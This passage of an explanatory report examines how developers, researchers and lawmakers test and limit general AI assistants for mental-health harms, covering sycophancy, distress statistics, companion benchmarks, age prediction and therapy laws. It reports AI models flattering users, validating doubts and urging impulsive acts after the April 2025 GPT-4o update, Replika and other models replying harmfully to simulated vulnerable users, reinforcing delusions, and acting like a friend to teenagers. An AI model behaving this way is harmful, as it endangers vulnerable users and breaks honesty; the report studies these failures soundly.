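Under this rule, Monday's confession could still affect ad selection in two ways. The user might return to Monday's conversation to ask about mattresses, which would make the insomnia part of the current chat. Or the assistant might use its memory and begin Friday's answer with "Since you've been sleeping badly", which would put the insomnia in text that the ad system could read. To prevent the second, OpenAI would have to keep remembered facts out of ad selection even after the assistant has repeated them.

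The user would have trouble finding out which of these had happened. The label identifies an ad but doesn't show what in the conversation triggered it. Asking ChatGPT is unreliable, because a separate system picks the ads and its answer might be only a guess. The user could ask for the mattress again with memory off and compare the answers, but a model's answers vary anyway, so one comparison would prove little.

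Outside researchers can do somewhat better with many accounts. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale study of who sees its ads. But bias in the answers is harder to detect, and Salvi and colleagues point out that auditors would need access to a system's instructions and logs.

Professional bans on dual relationships restrict therapists from selling products to their clients, and New York limits how companion products may use what children have previously told them. For an adult using ChatGPT, whether something they confided earlier can influence the help they get with a later purchase depends largely on OpenAI's own policy, which the company can change.

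## How do developers and outsiders test an assistant used for everything?

In early 2025, the safety tests that could stop OpenAI from releasing a new version of ChatGPT mostly concerned what a malicious user might do with it. Developers and outside researchers now also test how assistants treat users who are suicidal, delusional or too attached to the assistant. But people can have far more kinds of conversation with an assistant than anyone has tested thoroughly.

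### What the risk frameworks cover

Several large developers have a written framework for deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The first two mainly concern catastrophic misuse, such as help with building a biological weapon. The third is partly about loss of control, since an AI that can improve itself might outpace the people supervising it. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with the three GPT-5.6 models in July, rates all three "High" in the first two categories and below "High" in the third.

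Everyday psychological harm doesn't fit this design. The framework covers rare abilities that could cause a catastrophe, but a model doesn't need one to tell a manic user that their business plan is brilliant. The damage from one such reply may be small or invisible, and it becomes a large problem only because so many people use the product. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists the same three categories in its contents, so tests of users' wellbeing still have to be added to the release process separately.

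### The update that flattered everyone

That route opened after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

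The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably made sycophancy worse.

OpenAI had tested the update in four ways before releasing it. The update did well on automated tests of skills and behaviour. The safety tests covered malicious users and some high-stakes subjects, including suicide. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, although friendly models make better first impressions, as the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues showed. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well.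 None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were already studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when user ratings looked good. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" more than they had a year earlier, and said this use would become a larger part of its safety work.

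### How many users show signs of distress?

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of the percentage of users who showed signs of three serious problems. The last column of the table applies those percentages to a round one billion weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per billion users |
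|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

The groups overlap, and the message figure for suicide includes less explicit signs that the user figure excludes. Still, these estimates count people, unlike the studies of message shares.

OpenAI warned that small changes in its method could alter the numbers considerably. Rare conditions are hard to count because false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. Suppose 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier detects 630 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, that adds about 1,000 people, so most of its flags are false alarms. OpenAI did not publish the error rates that would let outsiders correct for this, so the true figures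 could be higher or lower.

### What OpenAI added to its tests

OpenAI had long tested how its models respond to suicide and self-harm. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania to its standard tests for future models. OpenAI confirmed the change when it released GPT-5.1.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model on the new tests. The share of acceptable answers rose from 51% to 98% for emotional reliance and from 27% to 93% for mental health. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the low starting scores. Another language model graded the answers against OpenAI's own policies.

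Clinicians who compared the October model with the older GPT-4o saw a smaller improvement. They found 39% fewer undesired answers in conversations about mental health and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance. The difference in baseline may explain part of the gap. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was desirable. A score of 98% therefore means the model follows OpenAI's rules very well, but experts might still dispute some of the answers that met those rules.

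On a test of factual questions, the October version's accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and its hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small and may be unrelated to the work on distress, but they illustrate why a developer that changes a general assistant for one domain has to test it again in the others.

By September 2026, the tests had become more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which language models played users in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Unlike OpenAI's standard tests, which grade only the final reply, these grade every reply, so a dangerous answer in the middle counts even if the model recovers. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas. It also did better on six tests for users under 18, covering eating disorders, sexual content, emotional reliance,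 self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

These tests are still a small part of the report. According to its table of contents, the report has less than a page on the simulated mental health conversations and more than 25 pages on how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but they suggest which questions OpenAI thinks are hardest.

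Anthropic and Meta also report results from HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of health conversations, according to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026). *HealthBench-Psych* tested 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations that concern mental health. The best models were statistically tied, so the test no longer shows which of them is safest. OpenAI considers the original HealthBench close to the limit of what it can measure in leading models. OpenAI also found that the test can reward long answers, which have more chances to meet the grading criteria but may not be what someone writing late at night wants. It now adjusts scores for length.

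A newer test covers more ordinary problems, including everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. OpenAI developed it with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced the test and noted that most earlier ones had concentrated on emergencies. Two weeks later it appeared in the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card for two other models.

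Anthropic has also measured Claude's behaviour in real use, with a classifier that detects sycophancy in the requests for personal guidance it counted in 2026. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude did worst in these two domains, which the overall average alone would not have shown.

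### Tests by outsiders

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, rates whole products. In October 2026 it judged ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" after finding that the product failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that Astra improved on all six of its tests for under-18s. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI compared a new model with an old one, while Common Sense Media judged whether a product was good enough for teenagers. A single rating is more useful to a parent than a table of scores, but it doesn't show a developer how often each failure occurs.

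Other outsiders test for behaviour that encourages users to bond with the assistant. INTIMA, a 2025 benchmark from the AI company Hugging Face, consists of 368 prompts about companionship. It classes a model's answers as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary, or neutral. Reinforcing answers were much more common in all the models tested, including general-purpose ones. But a warm answer to one message from a lonely user isn't necessarily wrong. Whether warmth becomes a problem depends on what the model does over many conversations, which single prompts can't show.

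Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested Replika in longer exchanges. They wrote nine fictional users who had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, or who identified as incels (men who blame women for their lack of a partner). A clinical psychologist chose the most plausible descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then played each user, partly because it could stay in the role without stopping to give safety warnings.

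Each simulated user first exchanged 40 ordinary messages with Replika about subjects such as family, work and hobbies, because a companion may treat a stranger differently. The 25 high-risk scenarios followed, each lasting up to 15 turns. Another model checked every message before it went to Replika and sent back any that were out of character to be rewritten.

Replika gave 1,674 replies, of which 15.2% were harmful. The rate was 62.5% when users with an eating disorder talked about compensating for food they had eaten, and 56.2% when users with PTSD talked about substance use. Replika mostly expressed curiosity and care, and hardly ever disapproval. The highest rates are each based on at most a few dozen replies. The researchers also chose the scenarios to provoke harmful replies, so an ordinary user would see far fewer of them.

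The same method would suit a general assistant if the 40 opening messages were about things like spreadsheets and recipes. The test would then show how the assistant responds when someone it has been helping with work suddenly mentions that they have stopped eating. Juneja and Lomidze also used Replika through its website, as a customer would, so they tested it with whatever memory and filters the product has.

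Researchers have already tested general assistants with simulated users on a much larger scale. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the mental health company Spring Health, built VERA-MH, a test that rates a chatbot on its conversations with simulated users at risk of suicide. In August 2026 the non-profit Transluce published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model versions, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulated ones more realistic.

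Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated a user's situation as a practical task. Some models would still help with a story that seemed to be about the user's own suicide, or occasionally with a farewell note to relatives. A general assistant is especially prone to this failure because writing is one of its main uses and a farewell note looks much like any other letter.

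### Why 300 kinds of conversation need 900,000 tests

Even a test with no failures leaves some doubt. If a model fails in a proportion p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

So 3,000 conversations without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

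A test result applies only to the kind of conversation tested. Suppose a developer distinguishes twenty domains, five groups of users (such as teenagers or people with psychosis) and three lengths of conversation, which makes 300 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in a given combination is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 conversations without a single failure, or 900,000 across all 300. To be 95% confident about all 300 at once, it would need about 2.6 million.

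Transluce's study was unusually large, but it averaged only about 650 conversations per model version, or about four per simulated user. Four conversations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

Even a failure rate of 0.1% may be too high. If 1.5 million people a week each have one conversation that shows signs of suicidal planning, the assistant would handle 1,500 of those conversations badly every week.

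Judging the conversations is a bigger obstacle than the computing power needed to generate them. At 20 replies each, 900,000 conversations would come to 18 million replies, less than 1% of the number of messages people sent to ChatGPT each day in mid-2025. A model would have to do the judging, and if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, people would have to review 9,000 false alarms. The developer would also have to repeat the whole test after each update, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year.

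### Can developers get by with fewer tests?

The calculation probably overstates the number of conversations needed, because it treats every cell as a separate problem even though the same model answers in all of them. A model that recognises suicidal intent during a maths lesson will probably recognise it during a conversation about cooking. If the 300 cells behaved like 30 groups, 90,000 conversations would be enough. Developers can also accept a higher failure rate where little is at stake, such as in suggestions for a novel, and put more effort into the dangerous cells.

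How far this helps depends on how similar the cells are, and the evidence on that is mixed. Refusals of openly harmful requests seem to carry over well between kinds of conversation. Sycophancy carries over less evenly, as Anthropic's figures for relationships and spirituality show, and models can drift away from their usual persona when a conversation turns personal. A developer therefore has to test a fair number of cells before it can tell which ones are safe to group. OpenAI similarly warns that finding no failures in some of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions doesn't establish that the model will behave well in other settings.

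Monitoring after release can find failures that no one thought to test for. When it released GPT-5.1, OpenAI said that measurements of live use show how common a risk is and how users' behaviour is changing, while tests before release focus on cases closer to the worst. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would probably not appear in a test of 3,000, but it would occur about 100 times in a million real ones. Within a few days of real use in April 2025, OpenAI recognised a problem that all its tests had missed.

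But by then the update had reached all of ChatGPT's GPT-4o users. A gradual release would expose fewer people, and OpenAI has promised to try some new versions on volunteers first. Monitoring also works best for failures visible in a single conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be spread across many messages or hidden in ordinary ones, and developers can't tell from a log that someone has stopped ringing their friends.

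Outsiders can't do this monitoring themselves, because only the developer has the conversations. Transluce got its information about real use through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Other researchers also need a company's permission, unless a law requires an audit.

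## What limits do developers set on particular uses?

Developers can set limits by topic (such as suicide), type of user (such as anyone under 18), behaviour (such as claiming to have feelings) or product (such as a separate section for health questions). The measures range from a few sentences of written guidance to refusing to offer a use. Most depend on software recognising what a conversation is about or who is typing, and it often gets this wrong.

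### Written principles

The lightest measure is a document that describes how a model should behave. OpenAI reorganised its version, the Model Spec, in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Care includes following a situation's social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). So the same document covers a legal letter and a conversation about grief, and the model has to work out which norms apply to each.

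OpenAI wants its models to warn users about bad decisions but not to make decisions for them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's example of a user about to send an angry email. The model can point out that the user may regret sending it, but shouldn't treat its guess about their later feelings as a choice they have already made. OpenAI has been firmer about emotional reliance. In October 2025 it added a section to its Model Spec on respecting users' ties to other people, which neither users nor businesses could override.

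Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a similar view. Claude may give emotional support, but should show that it cares about the person having other support too. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so relying on Claude for it is fine.

OpenAI explained in March 2026 that it has also committed to training its models for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time in the product that doesn't benefit them. Outsiders can't check this, because only the company can see what its training rewards.

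Models don't always follow the principles their developers set. The Model Spec already said that ChatGPT should not be sycophantic when OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users.

### Meta's leaked guidelines

A developer's rules can also be wrong. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed false statements about people if the chatbot added that they were untrue.

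Reuters reported that Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine. The company removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and said they were mistakes and inconsistent with its policies.

Such a mistake is hard for the company itself to catch. A contractor who followed the guidelines would have marked a romantic reply to a child as acceptable, and training on those judgements could have taught the model to write more such replies. The model would then have scored well on a test that used the same guidelines. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their principles, so outsiders can at least object to a bad rule without waiting for a leak.

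### Usage policies

Usage policies are rules for customers. OpenAI's policies prohibit using its services to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Anthropic requires businesses that use Claude for certain high-risk purposes, including health care and law, to have a qualified person review the output and to disclose that they use AI.

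These rules mainly affect companies that build products on a model. They make little difference to a person who asks ChatGPT about a rash, since the model will usually discuss it. When some users took OpenAI's October 2025 wording to mean that ChatGPT would stop discussing health, the company replied that nothing had changed. A company can enforce a policy by closing an account, but that makes little sense when the user's only breach was confiding in a chatbot.

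### Classifiers and routing

A classifier is a program that sorts messages into categories, such as "possible self-harm", so that the product can show a helpline, block a reply or flag the message for human review. Anthropic uses one in Claude's consumer app to decide when to display crisis resources. In November 2026 OpenAI released a tool that detects child sexual abuse material, along with interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help (OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*).

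Routing uses the same kind of detection to change which model answers. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some emotional or sensitive messages to a model it considered better at handling them, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's Nick Turley said that the system routed each message separately and that each switch was temporary. Many people who had chosen GPT-4o for its manner were angry that another model answered when they wrote about something personal.

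Routing message by message may also return someone to the ordinary model while they are still distressed, for example if they describe feeling hopeless and then ask for help with a cover letter.

A developer can reduce the need for routing by improving the ordinary model. OpenAI did this in October 2025 with help from more than 170 mental health experts and reported that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65% to 80%.

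### Break reminders, parental controls and trusted contacts

ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions since August 2025. The reminder depends only on how long the session has lasted, so it works equally well whether the user is discussing a divorce or Roman history. But the user can dismiss it with one tap, and someone who is awake at three in the morning because they feel desperate may have no better option than to keep talking.

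Since September 2025, parents who link their account to their teenager's have been able to set quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. They can't read the teenager's conversations. OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders in August 2026, when it launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026)).

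The alerts did badly in tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, the part of Common Sense Media that rated this version an unacceptable risk. Testers posing as teenagers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. A member of the institute recounts in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) that some of these conversations lasted an hour. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* suggests that they depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

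OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). A system that waits for a pattern before alerting parents would produce fewer false alarms, and parents who get several false alarms may start to ignore them. But a parent who has just linked an account probably expects an alert about a suicide plan on the first day.

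OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring a way for adults to name a trusted contact whom ChatGPT could reach in a severe crisis. This would avoid some of the problems of calling the police, because the user would choose the person and agree to the contact in advance. It wouldn't help people who have nobody to name, and they may be the ones who rely on an assistant most.

### Estimating a user's age

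Limits for teenagers work only if the product can identify teenagers. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would estimate users' ages and treat them as under 18 when it was unsure (Axios' *OpenAI is building a ChatGPT for teens* (2025)). The system reached consumer accounts in January 2026. It uses how long an account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and what age they gave, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics they discuss, and acknowledges that the method "is not perfect".

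An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can verify their age by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Some adults who use the assistant for tasks such as spreadsheets will still object to proving their age.

Users the system classifies as under 18 get ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, prompts and filters on the same product. OpenAI's rules for this version prohibit the model from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. In a statement quoted in *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the model shouldn't call itself a friend either.

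The system can make two kinds of error. In one set of internal results, it classed about 12% of minors as adults, The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports. With some 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would be 12 million people. OpenAI could lower the number by demanding stronger evidence of adulthood, but more adults would then lose access. Suppose that a stricter setting halved the first error and misplaced 5% of 900 million adults. Six million more minors would get the right version, and 45 million adults would get the wrong one. (The 5% is invented, because OpenAI hasn't published the real rate.)

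The Youth AI Safety Institute found no sign that the system corrected false ages. Its testers registered as adults, used the accounts over many days and even told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. The testers were presumably adults, so a system that looks at behaviour might have classified them as adults. Still, it seems a serious flaw that telling ChatGPT their age had no effect on the account.

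Jonas argues that without a teen version, teenagers will "go to a less safe model experience", Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports. Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the launch proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features at will and chooses to leave them on for adults. The claim that OpenAI can switch them off at will is too strong, because the institute found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it like a person. But it is fair to ask why OpenAI leaves these features on for adults. An adult may want a warm assistant, but some adults are as lonely as any fifteen-year-old, and OpenAI cannot identify them by their age.

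### A separate space for health

OpenAI opened a separate section for health questions, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. Users can connect medical records and fitness apps to it. Conversations there have their own memory, and OpenAI doesn't use them to train its main models. ChatGPT can draw on ordinary chats to answer a health question there, but information from the health section isn't available in ordinary chats. OpenAI says the section is meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat.

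This is mainly a limit on data. It would keep a blood test out of a later conversation about holiday insurance far more reliably than a promise in a usage policy could. But it protects only what people put there. Someone who asks for a dinner recipe and then mentions chest pains is still in the ordinary chat. ChatGPT can suggest moving, but a worried person may carry on typing. Emotional conversations fit even less well, since a quarrel with a partner may involve health, housing and money at once.

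### Models that answer only within a set scope

A stricter approach is to train a model to refuse everything outside its job. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of doing this. In one experiment, the researchers gave a small open model, Mistral-7B, a set of permitted language tasks, such as summarising news and judging whether a film review was positive. They trained it to refuse maths and programming, then tested it on kinds of request that were not in this training, such as a request for a recipe.

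| Method | Refused maths and programming | Refused unfamiliar requests | Wrongly refused permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 70% | 42% | 10% |
| Training on example answers and refusals | 95% | 28% | 1% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 100% | 54% | 1% |
| Circuit breakers | 100% | 79% | 10% |
| Classifier reading the model's internal activity | 100% | 91% | 19% |

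Training on examples worked very well for the subjects the examples covered, but worse than a bare prompt for new subjects. In other experiments, more varied examples of forbidden requests greatly improved the method. The classifier generalised best, but it rejected nearly a fifth of legitimate requests.

Circuit breakers are the least familiar of these methods. They change how the model represents a forbidden request internally. If h is the original representation and h′ the new one, training adds the penalty

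max(0, cos(h, h′))

for each forbidden request. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the penalty pushes the new representation away from the old one until the model can no longer answer properly. A second penalty, ‖h − h′‖², keeps the representations of permitted requests close to where they were.

These are small models from 2024, and the exact rates will have changed. The uses in the experiment were also much easier to separate than those in ordinary life. Film reviews and sums are easy to tell apart, but a eulogy is both a writing task and a conversation about grief. Yunis and colleagues trained their models to answer every forbidden request with the same sentence, "I cannot answer that." That reply is fine when a customer asks a shopping bot for a poem, but it may be the worst one available if the customer has just mentioned wanting to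 die. So even a narrow assistant needs some ability to deal with a crisis outside its scope.

For a general assistant, the methods could be more useful for recognising a domain than for blocking it. For example, a developer could use the classifier to apply stricter rules to conversations about medication. The developer could accept more false alarms than with blocking, because a false alarm would only make the answer more careful.

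### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

The strictest limit a developer can set is to refuse a use altogether. OpenAI came close to lifting its refusal to produce erotica. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow it for verified adults, as part of a principle to "treat adult users like adults". He said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that it now had the tools to relax those restrictions. After a backlash, he wrote that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world", Fortune (2025) reported. He described erotica as one example of giving adults more freedom.

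OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December 2025 and then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In late March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The objections came from several directions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, &amp; advisors revolt* (2026):

- Advisers on wellbeing feared unhealthy emotional attachment. One warned that ChatGPT could become a "sexy suicide coach". The advisory board opposed the plan unanimously, as The Decoder reports.
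- Some staff doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission. Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president for product policy, also opposed it and later lost her job. OpenAI attributed this to a sex discrimination complaint against her, which she denies, and not to her views on adult mode (TechSpot).
- Investors questioned why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".
- Engineers had trouble making the models produce sexual material without also producing illegal scenarios.

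Errors in age prediction made all of this worse. The Next Web puts the error rate at about 10% of users, while Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* and The Decoder both put it at 12%. Letting one child in eight get past might be tolerable for a filter on gory pictures, but it is much harder to defend when the adult version offers sexual content.

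OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. It also told reporters that it was concentrating on other products, and it had closed its video app, Sora, the same week. Both explanations can be true, but research could one day support a launch, whereas a company that sees the feature as a distraction may never run the research. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

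Microsoft ruled out products for simulated erotica from the start, in a statement by Mustafa Suleyman about a week after Altman's announcement. This loses the company little business, because most of its customers use Copilot for work. xAI, by contrast, gave Grok a "Spicy" mode and flirtatious companion characters. Its looser limits also had effects beyond those features. Users flooded X with images that Grok had altered to undress people, some of them minors, and TechSpot reports that this led to bans in some regions and forced xAI to make changes. Most of the people harmed had never used Grok, so "treating adults like adults" would not be a sufficient policy even if every user were an adult.

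### When the conversation changes subject

Suppose a sixteen-year-old is planning a history essay with ChatGPT. She mentions that she hasn't eaten since yesterday, asks how many calories are in an apple, and goes back to the essay.

A topic limit might catch the second message. The third is an ordinary question about food, so a classifier that reads it alone would find nothing to flag. By the fourth, a router that works message by message would have returned her to the usual model. Topic limits work better if the system remembers what triggered them, and OpenAI asks roughly this of its models in its new guidance on context. However, nobody wants an assistant to be overly careful with them for a year because of one bad evening.

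The limits for teenagers apply to all four messages because they are tied to her account rather than the subject. But if she gave a false date of birth when she signed up, she may have none of them. ChatGPT Health's protections never apply, since she had no reason to open it for an essay.

Limits on behaviour, such as never encouraging dependence, should also hold in every message. Only these limits could help an adult who comes to depend on ChatGPT through conversations about history, as some heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial may have done. They are also the hardest to enforce. Models drift from their usual persona in emotional conversations, and activation capping, which reduces that drift, is still a research method. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual roleplay but broke its promise not to act like a friend. A filter can recognise explicit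 sex in a single reply, but excessive friendliness is harder to detect because it is a matter of degree and each reply may seem kind on its own.

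## How does the law treat an assistant that can do everything?

Whether a law applies to an assistant that comforts someone depends largely on how the law defines the product. Medical device law depends on the purpose for which the maker offers the product, so it covers an app sold to treat depression but usually not ChatGPT, even if both give the same answer. Laws on AI therapy depend on the service a company provides, and most laws on companion chatbots depend on what the product can do. New York goes further and, from 1 January 2027, will ban several features in almost any chatbot a child might use, including flattery and using what the child confided the day before.

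### What the maker says the product is for

US law defines a medical device partly by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating a disease, and software can be a device. A company therefore generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a chatbot as a treatment for major depression, but generally doesn't need it to offer a chatbot for any task, even though some depressed users will ask that chatbot for help. Congress has also excluded from the definition software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, which gives companies that make wellbeing apps a reason to advertise relaxation and avoid mentioning anxiety disorders.

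The FDA can also infer a product's intended use from its advertising, its design and how the company sells it, so a disclaimer doesn't settle whether the product is a medical device. Still, the company's own description matters a great deal. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health supports medical care and isn't meant to diagnose or treat, and so denies the purposes that would make it a device.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which the agency had yet authorised. The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, then variations such as one sold without a prescription. All of these products were intended as treatment. Many people were already discussing their depression with general assistants, which mostly fall outside the FDA's regulation of medical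 devices.

Woebot's maker had tried to work within the FDA's rules. The company closed its app on 30 June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the agency's requirements. She also said the FDA had not yet worked out how to regulate language models. A founder has reason to blame the regulator, and Woebot also had to compete with free general-purpose assistants. But her account illustrates a problem with the intended-purpose test. A company that says its product treats an illness has to prove that the product is safe and works, while a company that makes no such claim can serve the same patients without that proof.

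EU medical device law similarly bases a product's intended purpose on the maker's label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. The regulation's preamble adds that general-purpose software isn't a medical device, even when people use it in health care.

The EU's AI Act uses a similar test to decide which AI systems are "high-risk" and so face its strictest duties for AI products, which don't apply yet. A system can be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or because its intended purpose appears on a list that includes hiring and marking students' work. Therapy and companionship are not on the list. A product sold to schools for marking essays would be high-risk, but a student pasting an essay into ChatGPT and asking for a grade wouldn't normally make ChatGPT high-risk. If another company took a general assistant and offered it for a high-risk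 purpose, that company would take on the provider's duties.

Some parts of the AI Act apply whatever a system's purpose. Makers of general-purpose models have duties, mainly about documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, large-scale risks. The Act also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from people's age or disability, if this distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. That could cover an assistant that made a lonely child dependent on it, but a regulator would have to show that it distorted the child's behaviour and that significant harm was likely.

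### Laws on AI therapy

Illinois, Nevada and Utah all passed laws on AI and mental health in 2025, but they define the regulated service differently.

Illinois prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. The law defines therapy broadly to include services that improve a person's mental health, but exempts peer support and self-help material that isn't presented as therapy.

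Nevada prohibits AI providers from claiming that their systems can give professional mental health care, and from programming a system to provide a service that would count as such care if a person provided it. Utah permits mental health chatbots but regulates them, for instance by restricting how suppliers target advertising using what people tell the chatbot. Its law covers a chatbot that holds therapist-like conversations if the supplier presents it as therapy or a reasonable person would believe it can provide therapy.

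The simplest way for a general assistant to avoid these laws is never to call itself a therapist. That is less certain to work in Illinois and Nevada, where the laws depend on the service provided as well as the label. If an assistant takes someone through a standard exercise for panic attacks, a regulator could call that treatment, while the developer could compare it to a page in a self-help book. The comparison is weaker if the assistant remembers the person's symptoms and adjusts the exercise every week.

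At least five more states have since passed laws on mental health chatbots: Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists them alongside the first three. Colorado has extended the restriction to other professions, so a chatbot there may not present itself as a dietitian or a lawyer either.

### What the product is capable of

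California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The definition covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by showing human-like traits and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance.

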